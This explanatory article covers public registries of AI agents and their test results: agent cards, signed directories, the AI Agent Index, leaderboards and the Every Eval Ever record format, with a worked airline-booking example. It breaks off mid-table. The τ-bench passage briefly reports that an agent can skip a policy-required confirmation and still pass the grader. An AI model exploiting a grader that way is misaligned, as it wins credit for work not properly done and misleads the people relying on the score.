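# Public registries of AI agents and their evaluation results: what they standardise and what they miss

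## What is a public registry of AI agents and evaluation results?

A public registry of AI agents is a collection of records, open to anyone, about AI agents, their test results, or both. An AI agent is a trained model, usually a large language model, joined to software that lets it carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and placing an order. Universities, companies, volunteers and governments run such registries, which differ greatly in size and detail. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared database with test results for 22,235 models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers only 30 agents but fills in 45 fields of information on each.

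Staufer and colleagues found that definitions of "agent" vary between fields. They set a working threshold for their index instead of choosing one definition. Among other things, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own to be included.

### An agent, fifty tasks and a score

Suppose a software company builds an agent that changes airline bookings. A traveller asks to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday. The agent should find the reservation, check the airline's rules, pick a flight and charge the difference to the right card.

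The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up or change a booking by itself, so the company wraps it in a *scaffold*, and the two together make the *agent*. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions (here, the airline's rules), offers it a set of tools (look up a reservation, search flights, change a booking, charge a card), stores the conversation so far and runs a loop. On each turn, the model writes the next action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The loop ends when the model writes a closing reply or after a set number of steps, say 30.

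The company tests the agent on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This benchmark has 50 tasks, each consisting of a traveller's request, a starting state of the reservation database, and the state the database should be in when the agent finishes. Separate software, called the *harness*, runs the test. For each task, it loads a fresh copy of the database, starts the agent, supplies the traveller's side of the conversation, and logs every message and tool call. The full log of one attempt at one task is a *rollout*. A *grader* then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here the grader is a short program, but for other tasks it may be another model or a person.

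The grader has to inspect the database, because the agent's closing message proves little. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same example. An agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

The invented benchmark closely resembles a real one, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 50 airline tasks. The tasks use a fictional database of 300 flights between 20 American cities, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer. Each task allows exactly one correct final database, so grading can be automatic: an attempt earns 1 if the database matches and the agent's replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. This rule is fast, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can skip a confirmation that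 the policy requires and still earn the point. Grading can also be too strict. On the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but it failed the task.

The *reporting rule* is the procedure for turning rollouts into a published score, including how to count rollouts that crash. Suppose the invented agent succeeds in 31 of its 50 rollouts, fails in 15, and can't finish the other 4 because the reservation system crashes. If the company counts the crashes as failures, the score is 31 out of 50, or 62%. If it drops them, the score is 31 out of 46, or 67%.

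It also specifies how to score repeated attempts, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Three different scores can correctly describe an agent that succeeds in three out of four attempts, each independent of the others. Its average success rate is 75%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three tries, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Yao and colleagues introduced this last measure, called pass^k for k tries, because an airline needs an agent that works every time.

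When the company publishes the score, it creates a *result record*, which includes the score, who produced it, which agent was tested and under which settings. This result is *first-party* because the company tested its own product. A score from an independent tester would be *third-party*. A *leaderboard* ranks such scores.

### Why an agent needs a longer entry than a model

An entry for a model can be fairly short, giving its developer, name, version and how to get access to it. The booking agent's entry needs far more detail, because changing its step limit, tools or instructions produces a different agent even though the model's name stays the same. If the step limit is cut from 30 to 10, the agent may run out of steps halfway through requests that involve several passengers. Without the tool that searches flights, it can cancel a trip but can't find a replacement. Adding an instruction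 to ask before charging a card probably makes the agent safer and slower, but the effect on its score is hard to predict.

People who test agents professionally treat it as basic that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide says. The Open Agent Leaderboard, a public benchmark, scores whole agents because the same model can give very different results depending on the agent around it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the choice of scaffold strongly affects both what a run costs and how often it succeeds. It also reports that earlier testers had run the same scaffold with four or more of the paper's models on only two of its nine benchmarks. On the other seven, a reader who saw one model outscore another could seldom tell whether the model or the scaffold had made the difference.

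A useful entry for an agent lists the model and scaffold versions, the instructions, the tools and what they are allowed to access, any memory that carries over between tasks, and the limits on steps, time and spending. A useful result also lists the benchmark and its version, the harness, the grader, the number of attempts and the reporting rule.

Anthropic calls the test software an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold, which is part of the agent, an "agent harness". Other writers shorten both to "harness". A record that gives only "harness: version 2" could mean either one, so readers can't tell whether a score reflects a new version of the agent or of the test.

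### Five kinds of registry

Registries are easiest to tell apart by what they store and who fills them.

- Directories hold descriptions and addresses for finding agents: in the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, one of five systems that Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compare in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, publishers post signed records of what their agents can do.
- Indexes document agents in depth: researchers compile the AI Agent Index from public information and then ask the developers for corrections.
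- Databases of results gather scores from many places: Every Eval Ever takes records from contributors, who can use its converters to bring existing test logs into one format.
- Some leaderboards publish only tests that their operators run: for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a team based at Princeton University ran 21,730 rollouts on its own harness.
- Official registers exist because a law demands them: the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to enter them in a database that, under the European Commission's *Article 71* text, the Commission itself controls.

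These categories are approximate. The Open Agent Leaderboard ranks agents, but it also works like a shared database in that outsiders can run its software and submit their results. The EU database covers AI systems, whether or not they are agents, whose intended use the Act lists as high-risk, along with systems whose providers claim an exemption from that label. An agent that rebooks flights would probably never appear in it.

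### Finding, comparing, holding to account

Much confusion about registries comes from expecting one kind to do another's job. Three purposes are in play, and each needs different information.

Finding an agent takes an address, a description of its skills and some proof of identity. Suppose the traveller's own assistant program has to find the airline's booking agent and make sure it is not an impostor. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification, still in draft, that ties an agent's name to an internet domain and to certificates, so that another program can check the agent's identity. This check establishes who published the agent but not whether it can rebook a flight, because the publisher writes the list of skills, even when that list is signed.

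Comparing agents requires the same tasks, grader and reporting rule, plus enough detail on each agent to show how they differ. It doesn't require a contact address, and the agents need not be for sale. For their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues put models into scaffolds such as SWE-Agent, a research system for repairing code. Staufer and colleagues' index includes only products that the public can use, such as ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and the team ran no benchmarks on these products. Someone who reads about a product in the index and then looks for its score on the leaderboard may find the product's model in a different scaffold, but by the reasoning above, that score is for a different agent.

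A court or regulator needs a name to hold someone accountable. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Model Registries* that registration is often the first step toward legal action. Their plainest example is the company register. A company that registers has to name a person or entity with authority to receive legal papers, and others can then sue the company. McKernon and colleagues find the same logic in the US Food and Drug Administration's lists of drug makers and medical devices, and in the EU's chemicals register, which covers every substance that a firm makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year.

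The EU's AI database follows this pattern. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* text lists thirteen items for the provider of a high-risk system to file, including the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, whether it is on the market or recalled, any certificate, and the instructions for use. None of the thirteen is a benchmark score. A complete entry would let an injured person find the responsible company, but it would barely help a buyer choose between two products. This is partly theoretical for now, because the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

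One registry could serve more than one purpose. The national registry that McKernon and colleagues propose for the most advanced models would hold both legal details and the results of developers' own evaluations. But they also recommend a degree of confidentiality, and the public can't use scores that only officials can read to compare models.

### Where the idea comes from

Today's registries descend from at least three older practices, of which the leaderboard is the oldest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA had funded early AI research and heard large promises, but struggled to tell whether anything was improving. In the late 1980s it adopted what was later called the Common Task Framework, in which researchers work on one concrete problem with the same public data, and their systems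 are scored on data they have never seen. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers.

The classic benchmarks that followed were simple objects. In MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the model f receives an image xᵢ and returns a digit, and a metric ℓ compares that digit with the correct label yᵢ. The published error is the average over all n test images:

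(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is a single trained model, and naming it nearly describes the test. For the booking agent, f would have to stand for the model, the scaffold and the step limit together. Each xᵢ would be a database plus a traveller who replies to the agent, and two runs on the same xᵢ could end differently. Agent leaderboards inherited the one-line ranking from benchmarks like MNIST, where a single line could describe a test almost completely.

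Documentation has a separate and shorter history. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that every released model come with a short document describing its intended uses and its performance under various conditions, such as across age groups or skin types. A model card covers one model and is normally written by the developer, whereas an index collects comparable descriptions in one place, and outsiders can write them. In *The AI Agent Index* (2025), Casper, Bailey and colleagues extended the idea to agents and called their collection the first public database of deployed agentic systems. Documentation of test results came later. Batzner and colleagues (2026) name model cards and similar documents for datasets as forerunners, and see the documentation of results as the remaining gap.

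The directories resemble software package registries, the services from which programmers download each other's code by name and version. One directory, the MCP Registry, depends on these services directly. It lists servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. As Singh and colleagues explain, it stores only descriptions of the servers. The servers' code stays on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, three long-established package services that the MCP Registry relies on for the code's security.

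## How does a registry identify an agent and its version?

A programmer who installs version 1.2.0 of a package from npm gets the same files today as last month, so a bug report about 1.2.0 stays useful. Agent directories have copied package registries' system of names and version numbers, but an agent is rarely just a set of files. It is usually a service on its publisher's computers, and it often calls a model that runs on another company's. To attach a score to one agent, a reader needs to know who published its description, whether the description has changed since, and whether the running service still matches it. Directories are fairly good at proving who published a description, and some can show whether it has changed, but they offer almost no evidence about the running service.

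### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, is a standard way for agents to send each other work. An agent that supports it publishes an *agent card*, a short file at a fixed path on its own web domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as a name, a description, a version, the addresses where the agent takes requests, the protocol features it supports, the kinds of input and output it handles, and a list of skills. The invented airline agent's card might list the name "Booking Assistant", version 1.0.0 and one skill, "change-flight", with a one-line description and a few tags. The provider's name and a digital signature are optional.

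None of these fields records the model, the instructions or the tools, because the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Storyteq, which documents the cards its own agents serve, tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model choice. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but doesn't mention testing.

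If the publisher signs the card, a reader can verify that whoever holds the publisher's key approved this exact text. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the checking software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, then fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature against that form. An unsigned card is weaker evidence, but it still comes from the publisher's own domain.

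Agent cards are rare so far. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes a probe of every web host listed in APIs.io, a catalogue of companies' programming interfaces. 20,185 hosts answered, but only 65 providers served a card. Fifteen of those 65 kept the card at an old path that software following the current protocol doesn't check. At least two cards, from the software company Pydantic and the concert archive Phish.in, lead to an MCP server, which is a set of tools, so a card doesn't prove that there is an agent behind it. Lane also graded how well the cards follow the format, but those grades look unreliable because Lane faults cards for using a field name that specification.website lists as required.

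A registry can collect cards from many domains and let users search them by skill or provider. The A2A Project suggests such registries for companies and marketplaces but doesn't specify how registration should work, so each registry decides how carefully to check whoever submits a card.

### Proof of who publishes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which lists tool servers rather than whole agents, has stricter rules about names. A programmer who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only names that begin with io.github.alice. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, she must be an owner of that organisation, because otherwise any member could overwrite its listings.

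If the airline wants a name based on its own web domain, it has to prove that it controls the domain. It generates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public key in a file on its website or in a DNS record (an entry in the internet's domain name system). When it logs in, its software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key. An impostor without control of the domain's records or website can't pass this check.

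The login proves that the publisher controls an account or a domain, but nothing about the server. The registry's launch post, from Model Context Protocol (2025), calls the entries "self-reported information". Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, the operators remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't function at all, but leave up buggy servers and servers with known kinds of security hole. They advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

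According to the Model Context Protocol versioning guide, each listing also needs a version string, which nobody can change or reuse after publication. That rule is sound, but the "latest" label can mislead. The registry accepts any text as a version, and if it can't read the text as an ordinary version number, it marks that entry as the latest. A server version published as "spring-fix" would therefore replace 2.0.0 as the latest version, even if 2.0.0 were the better release.

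Versions are also hard to pin down for remote servers, because the record holds an address and no package. The publisher can replace the software at that address at any time, and the registry entry for that version stays the same. Two publishers may also list the same address under different names, so the Model Context Protocol documentation tells users to identify a record by its name and version, and not to treat a shared address as evidence of ownership or endorsement.

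### Versions, retractions and signatures

*Agent Registry (AREG)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes applying the conventions of package registries to AI agents. It sets out a format for registry entries and rules for the servers that hold them. Published in August 2026, it is an internet-draft, a working paper in the process that produces internet standards, and will expire in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

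An AREG entry describes one version of one agent. It contains an identifier that stays the same across all versions, the version number, the publisher's name and website, and the address of the agent's definition. The definition is a file that compatible software can load and run, and the registry keeps no copy of it. After publication, nobody may change the address, the signature or the publication time, so a corrected definition needs a new version number and a new entry.

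The signature lets users detect a replaced definition. Suppose someone breaks into the airline's web server and replaces the definition of version 1.0.0. If a user's software checks the downloaded file against the signature stored in the registry, the check fails because the signature belongs to the old text. But signatures are optional in AREG, and without one the user can't detect the change.

A publisher can also retract, or "yank", a version. The draft requires this when, for example, someone finds a security hole in the definition. The entry stays in the registry with the reason attached, anyone who requests that version gets an error and the reason, and the publisher can't undo the retraction. This helps with test results because an old score still points to a record. But the draft's rule against duplicates covers only versions that the publisher has not retracted, so a publisher could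 perhaps reuse a retracted number for a different definition.

Van Bussel acknowledges other limits. AREG relies on each registry's own login to establish who a publisher is, so anyone who steals an account can publish malicious entries. If a key leaks, the only remedy is for the publisher to replace it and users to fetch the new one. Registry operators certify their own compliance.

In the AGNTCY directory, a record's address is a *digest*, a short string that software computes from the record itself, so changing a single letter of the record changes its address (AGNTCY, 2026). Singh and colleagues note that the format also has room for the models, tools and data sources an agent depends on, which A2A cards lack. Reliable identification still depends partly on how strictly software applies the checks. In AGNTCY's own example code, an application skips any record whose signature fails, but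 only logs a warning and continues if the check on the publisher's name fails.

All of these checks apply to documents. If a company downloads a signed AREG definition and runs it on its own machines, it has verified part of the agent itself. But a traveller who uses the airline's hosted agent has verified only a file, and has to trust that the airline runs what is in it.

### One name, four agents

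Suppose the airline publishes Booking Assistant 1.0.0 on 1 March, with a valid card and a signed definition. The definition identifies the model by a general name, which the model's maker can later reassign to a newer model, and the flight-search tool by its web address. A tester runs the agent on the 50 booking tasks, and it succeeds in 31, or 62%.

In April, the model's maker points the general name to a newer model. In June, the airline changes the search tool to stop returning partner airlines' flights. In August, the airline's lawyers ask for an instruction to confirm every charge, and an engineer adds it to the live service without publishing a new definition. Four different agents have now run under the same name and version number. In September, the card is unchanged, the domain is still correct and the signature on the definition is still valid.

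A second tester repeats the 50 tasks and gets 38 successes, or 76%. The registry gives no hint of why the score rose. The three changes could combine in eight ways (2³), and the testers have measured only two of the eight. Luck is another candidate. If each run is an independent sample, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 14 points is only about one and a half standard errors. With a fixed agent, the testers could repeat the runs until luck averaged out. Here, the March agent no longer exists.

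The airline made only two of these changes, and it might not have noticed the third. Staufer and colleagues find that almost all of the 30 products in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so an update at one model company can alter many agents at once. The model can also vary between users. The index's entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives its model as "Any Claude model", with a default that depends on the subscription. Two people who use Claude Code on the same afternoon may therefore be using different agents, and result databases also spell the model's name inconsistently.

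### What a tester would have to pin

To *pin* a part of an agent is to fix it to one exact version that a later tester can also obtain. A complete record would pin every part that can change the agent's behaviour, but an outsider can pin few of these parts in a closed service.

| Part of the agent | What would pin it | What an outsider can do with a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated release or a digest of the trained network | Request a dated release, if the company offers one and keeps it running |
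| Instructions | The full text | Usually nothing, because the company keeps the text private |
| Scaffold | The exact version of the code | Note the product's visible version number, if it has one |
| Tools | A version and a list of permissions for each tool | List the tools that are visible in use |
| Memory and outside data | A saved copy of the starting state | Start from a new account; live websites will still change |
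| Limits and settings | Caps on steps, time and spending; randomness settings | Record the options that the product shows |

A company that wants to keep its instructions secret could still publish a digest of them. Outsiders could then see that the text had changed, but not how, and they would have to trust the company that the live service uses that text. Without a digest, an outsider can at best record the date, the subscription and every visible setting, save the rollouts, and rerun a few tasks from time to time to catch a change. The result then applies to the product as it was on the recorded date.

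Staufer and colleagues classify 23 of the 30 agents they studied as fully closed at the product level. The other seven publish their scaffold code, which a tester can pin to a specific version, but any hosted model the agent calls can still change.

Identifying an agent is also a problem for the websites it visits. ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the index that signs its web requests, so a website can verify that a request came from it. The signature identifies the product but not its version. Seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and IP addresses that a website can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

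### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index covers agents whose publishers have written no card, or a thin one. Its 2025 edition, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, describes products as of 31 December 2025. The team used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and applied three sets of criteria. First, a product had to act with some independence, pursue goals through several steps, change things in its surroundings and handle varied tasks. Second, it had to be important, which could mean at least 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth a billion dollars, belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. Third, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and suited to general work. Thirty products met all three sets: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise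 platforms.

The 45 fields include the price, the developer's legal name, the memory design, the emergency stop and any outside safety tests. Seven of the authors divided up the fields so that the same person judged each one for every product. They worked from websites, documentation, demonstrations and policies, and a second person reviewed every entry. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. Many directories don't make this distinction.

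On 12 December 2025 the team sent every company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded in some form, but the team received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The entries are therefore based mostly on public information, and where a test is left blank, the company may still have run it privately.

Of the 1,350 entries, 227 have no information, and 135 of those are in the eight of 45 fields that concern safety and evaluation. In those eight fields, 56% of entries are empty, compared with about 8% in the rest. The team found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Enterprise platforms had the largest share of missing safety entries, at 66%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only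 one.

Staufer and colleagues also looked for safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. They count four agents with such documents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The distinction between agent and model is hard to maintain. For evaluations, the Claude Code entry cites the report on a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That report has a section on misuse of agents. Elsewhere they count only two agents with dedicated reports.

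The 2024 edition covered more systems than the 2025 edition, but in less detail. It listed 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, including research projects and robots, and most specialised in software engineering or computer use. The 2025 edition listed only 30 because its stricter criteria excluded single-purpose agents. It also added 16 new fields and kept only nine unchanged, so most direct comparisons between the two years aren't possible. Both editions found little public information about safety.

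The AI Agent Index identifies agents loosely, and its 2024 and 2025 editions do so in different ways. The 2024 edition put different releases of a system under one entry, along with versions built on different models. A hypothetical "HelpfulAgent" would have had one entry whether it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the 2025 edition described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, which may differ from what most customers run. Both choices make sense for a survey of products, but neither specifies the exact system that a benchmark score would apply to.

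### Expert depth and publisher coverage

An index written by experts takes a lot of work to compile. Staufer and colleagues needed seven annotators, second reviewers and a month of correspondence to cover 30 products, while AIAgentsList.com, one of the lists they used for cross-checking, has more than 600. When publishers fill a directory themselves, they can add entries with little effort, and they know when their own product changes. But they have little reason to fill in a field that could make their product look bad, and neither A2A nor AREG requires them to describe safety tests.

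The 56% figure was possible only because the experts ask every developer the same questions and record when they get no answer. The team accepts corrections, but the index is still a snapshot, and an agent like the airline's could change three times before the next edition. A directory with dated, unchangeable versions would suit such an agent better, provided that its publisher released a new version after every change, even if the definition stayed the same.

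### Evaluation results in directories

Directories have made room for quality ratings, but many of their scores measure something else. APIs.io grades each agent card on its format. In AGNTCY's example of a search for help booking a flight to Tokyo, a "Travel Concierge" gets a score of 95, which appears to rate how well the entry matches the query. The official MCP Registry leaves ratings to others. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, marketplaces that copy the registry's data are expected to add their own community ratings and security checks.

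The AI Agent Index has a field for benchmark results, but it contains only figures that developers reported. Staufer and colleagues found such results for nine of the 30 agents.

Registries could include independent results as signed statements from third parties. AGNTCY describes a catalogue format, AI Catalog, in which entries can include attestations about an agent and proof of its publisher's identity. A testing laboratory could in principle publish a score as an attestation. The signature would show who issued the score but not whether it was correct, and the laboratory would still have to specify what it tested. If the laboratory wrote only "Booking Assistant 1.0.0", the score could belong to any of the four agents that have had that name.

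## What must a result record contain, and how much of it is published?

In 2023, readers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower there on MMLU than in the paper by its developer, Meta. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, retested the model with three public versions of the MMLU code and got scores of 63.7%, 63.6% and 48.8%.

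Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the three programs use the same questions but determine the model's answer differently. MMLU's original code compares only the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, lets the model write its answer and gives a point only for the right letter. If the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", it scores nothing in HELM but can still earn the point under the original code. The LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of a letter and its text, which produced the 48.8%. The prompts also differed slightly, as EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject.

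No conversion factor could reconcile MMLU scores from HELM and EleutherAI's harness, because the two can rank models differently. LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by 6.6 points in HELM but lost to it by 3.9 points in EleutherAI's harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher in EleutherAI's harness than in HELM (33.3% against 25.6%). Anyone who reads "MMLU: 48.8%" therefore needs to know which harness produced the score. They also need the version, because EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original implementation.

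### The blocks of a record

Every Eval Ever, the shared database of test results, uses a standard format in which each record describes one test run of one model. The record is a JSON file, a text file of named fields that people and programs can both read. Batzner and colleagues chose the fields through open discussion, with structured comments from about 40 researchers and less structured feedback from about 110. They included a field only if it appeared in at least one existing source, most contributors thought it mattered for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could report it in future.

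The *source* block records who produced the result and how it reached the database. One field separates scores copied from a paper or leaderboard from scores taken directly from a test run. Another, `evaluator_relationship`, gives the tester's relationship to the model, such as first-party or third-party. Contributors were still asking for a clearer definition of this field in July 2026, according to *Review summary*, a list of 79 open comments on the format from the EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind the project. Part of the confusion comes from aggregators. When the site LLM Stats republishes a developer's own score, a contributor could call the result third-party because LLM Stats is independent, or first-party because the developer ran the test. A proposed fix would classify results by who ran the test.

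The *model* block records which model was tested and whether the tester ran it through a company's online service or with software on their own machines. This matters because the same model can give different outputs on different services.

Settings that affect the model's output have their own block. The most common are the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, and the maximum length of a reply. For agents, the block can also record the prompt, tools, limits and sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent works). A contributor who doesn't know a setting should leave it out rather than fill in a likely default.

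The *results* block has one entry for each metric, with the score, the range of possible scores and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a test for toxic language and poor on a coding test. Even the metric's name can mislead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, but testers calculate it in more than one way from the same total error L:

token perplexity = exp(L / number of tokens)

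word perplexity = exp(L / number of words)

Models cut text into tokens, which are often parts of words. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Llama-2-7B has a token perplexity of 5.47 and a word perplexity of 8.79. The ratio of their logarithms, about 1.28, is the average number of tokens per word. Both figures describe the same predictions, but a reader who compared 5.47 in one paper with 8.79 in another would think the second result was much worse.

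An optional companion file records each task's input, output, score, time taken and any error. For an agent, it can hold the full exchange of messages and tool calls, which amounts to the rollout. Each task also gets a digest computed from its text and reference answer, so two testers can match their tasks even if they numbered them differently.

### A record for the booking agent

Suppose an independent laboratory tested the airline's Booking Assistant on 2 March and wrote up the result a day later. A shortened record, with the agent's settings in simplified form, might look like this:

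```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "booking-50/example-ai_model-m/1772496000",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-03-02",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1772496000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Test Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "booking-harness", "version": "2.1"},
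  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-ai/model-m",
    "inference_platform": "example-ai",
    "additional_details": {"agent": "Booking Assistant 1.0.0"}
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Booking-50",
    "source_data": {"dataset_name": "Booking-50", "source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {
      "evaluation_description": "Share of 50 tasks solved, one attempt each; crashes count as failures",
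      "lower_is_better": false,
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.62},
    "generation_config": {
      "temperature": 0,
      "max_tokens": 4096,
      "eval_plan": "find reservation, check policy, rebook, charge",
      "eval_limits": {"steps": 30}
    }
  }]
}
```

This is far more informative than "62%", but the agent's name, its version and the reporting rule all depend on what the laboratory chose to write. The format has a top-level block for a model but none for an agent, and it forbids extra top-level blocks. The agent's name and version therefore go into `additional_details`, an open-ended field where another laboratory might record them differently or leave them out. The reporting rule is free text, so if the laboratory had written only "share of tasks solved", readers couldn't tell whether it had counted crashes.

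The test date, `evaluation_timestamp`, is also optional, although the format requires `retrieved_timestamp`, the time when someone created the record. Because the general name "model-m" moved to a newer model in April, a reader needs the test date to tell that this run used the older one. If a contributor had copied the score from a web page in May and left out the test date, the record would point to the wrong model.

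### Blanks, conflicts and converters

Few testers would write such a file by hand, so the project supplies converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect AI records a run in one structured log, including an agent's tools and limits. HELM spreads the same information over at least four files, so its converter has to combine them into one record. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards, including several that rank agents.

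Small decisions in conversion can affect the data. When a task has no numeric score, the converter for EleutherAI's harness writes a 0 and marks the answer wrong, so in the file for individual tasks, a missing grade looks the same as a failure.

Before a record enters the database, software checks that the required fields are present, that each holds the right type of data and that the parts of the record are consistent with each other. It also warns of likely duplicates. These checks cover only the form of a record, so they can't reveal, for example, whether the laboratory really used a temperature of 0.

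The software also accepts records with most of the optional fields blank. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a strict standard would exclude most existing results, and a score with visibly missing information is more useful than no score. They keep conflicting records for a similar reason. Both LLaMA-65B scores are valid entries, each with its harness named, and the maintainers don't decide which of two properly run tests is right. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the software would issue a warning and accept it, and anyone who needed to know the harness could filter that record out.

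I think this is the better choice for an archive, because a strict database would have kept one score or neither, which would have hidden the LLaMA problem.

This makes extra work for users, who have to decide which records are duplicates and which are comparable. Some of the gaps are also hard to interpret. In July 2026 the contributors still hadn't settled whether to write "unknown" in every kind of empty field. The format also had no flag for averages, so HELM's "mean win rate" over a whole suite looked like a score on another benchmark.

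### Joining the records

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site that builds on Every Eval Ever and tries to sort out such problems. The site combines the result records with model catalogues and with benchmark descriptions, which a language model drafts from papers and code repositories.

The site files every score under up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that bundles several benchmarks, the benchmark itself, a split (a part of the benchmark), and the metric. A claim about GPT-5 on "MATH", for example, might be filed under the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis index, a 500-question benchmark called MATH-500, its advanced questions, and accuracy. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and an average of 0.634. The site splits it into six results, files five under their benchmarks, and marks the average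 as a summary so that it isn't counted as a sixth benchmark.

The site also has to recognise different spellings of one name. Every Eval Ever's list of its most-tested models counts "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604) separately. Combined, they would overtake GPT-4 (1,211) for second place. Evaluation Cards first looks for an exact match in a table of known names, then ignores capitals and punctuation, then removes a few known endings. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review.

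Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type by hand and found that the matching was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, all three names would be right for only about two-thirds of results (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774 ≈ 0.66). The true share may well be higher, because popular names account for many results and are probably easier to match. But the team had tuned the matching on the same database, so it could be less accurate on new data. Wrongly merging names can make two tests seem to disagree, and missing a match can hide that two organisations tested the same thing.

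### Four signals

For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, or in one case for each benchmark, the site computes four signals.

*Reproducibility* is a yes-or-no check that a record includes the settings a tester would need to repeat the run. The June 2026 paper requires the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the plan and the limits. Any missing setting flags the result. The check is deliberately minimal and ignores hardware and random seeds, so a result can pass and still be impossible to repeat exactly.

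*Completeness* is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results, including its goals, its scoring and its known limitations:

C = (1/28) · Σ s(f)

Here s(f) is 1 if field f has content and 0 if it is blank, with fractions for fields that have several parts.

*Provenance* covers who reported the score, whether anyone else has reported it, and which risks the benchmark's description mentions. It depends on the relationship field, which contributors find unclear.

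*Comparability* flags a large spread between scores for the same combination, whether they come from different set-ups or from different organisations. The threshold is 5% of the metric's range:

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

The two LLaMA-65B scores give (63.7 − 48.8) / 100 = 0.149, nearly three times the threshold. But the rule doesn't account for chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, which matters for agents because their benchmarks are often small. If the booking agent's true success rate stays at 62%, its scores on two tests of 50 tasks will still differ by more than 5 points about six times in ten. A flag on a 50-task benchmark is therefore weak evidence that anything in the set-up differed.

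### How many fields have content

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field has content in the 31 reporting formats that feed the database.

| Field | Average share filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
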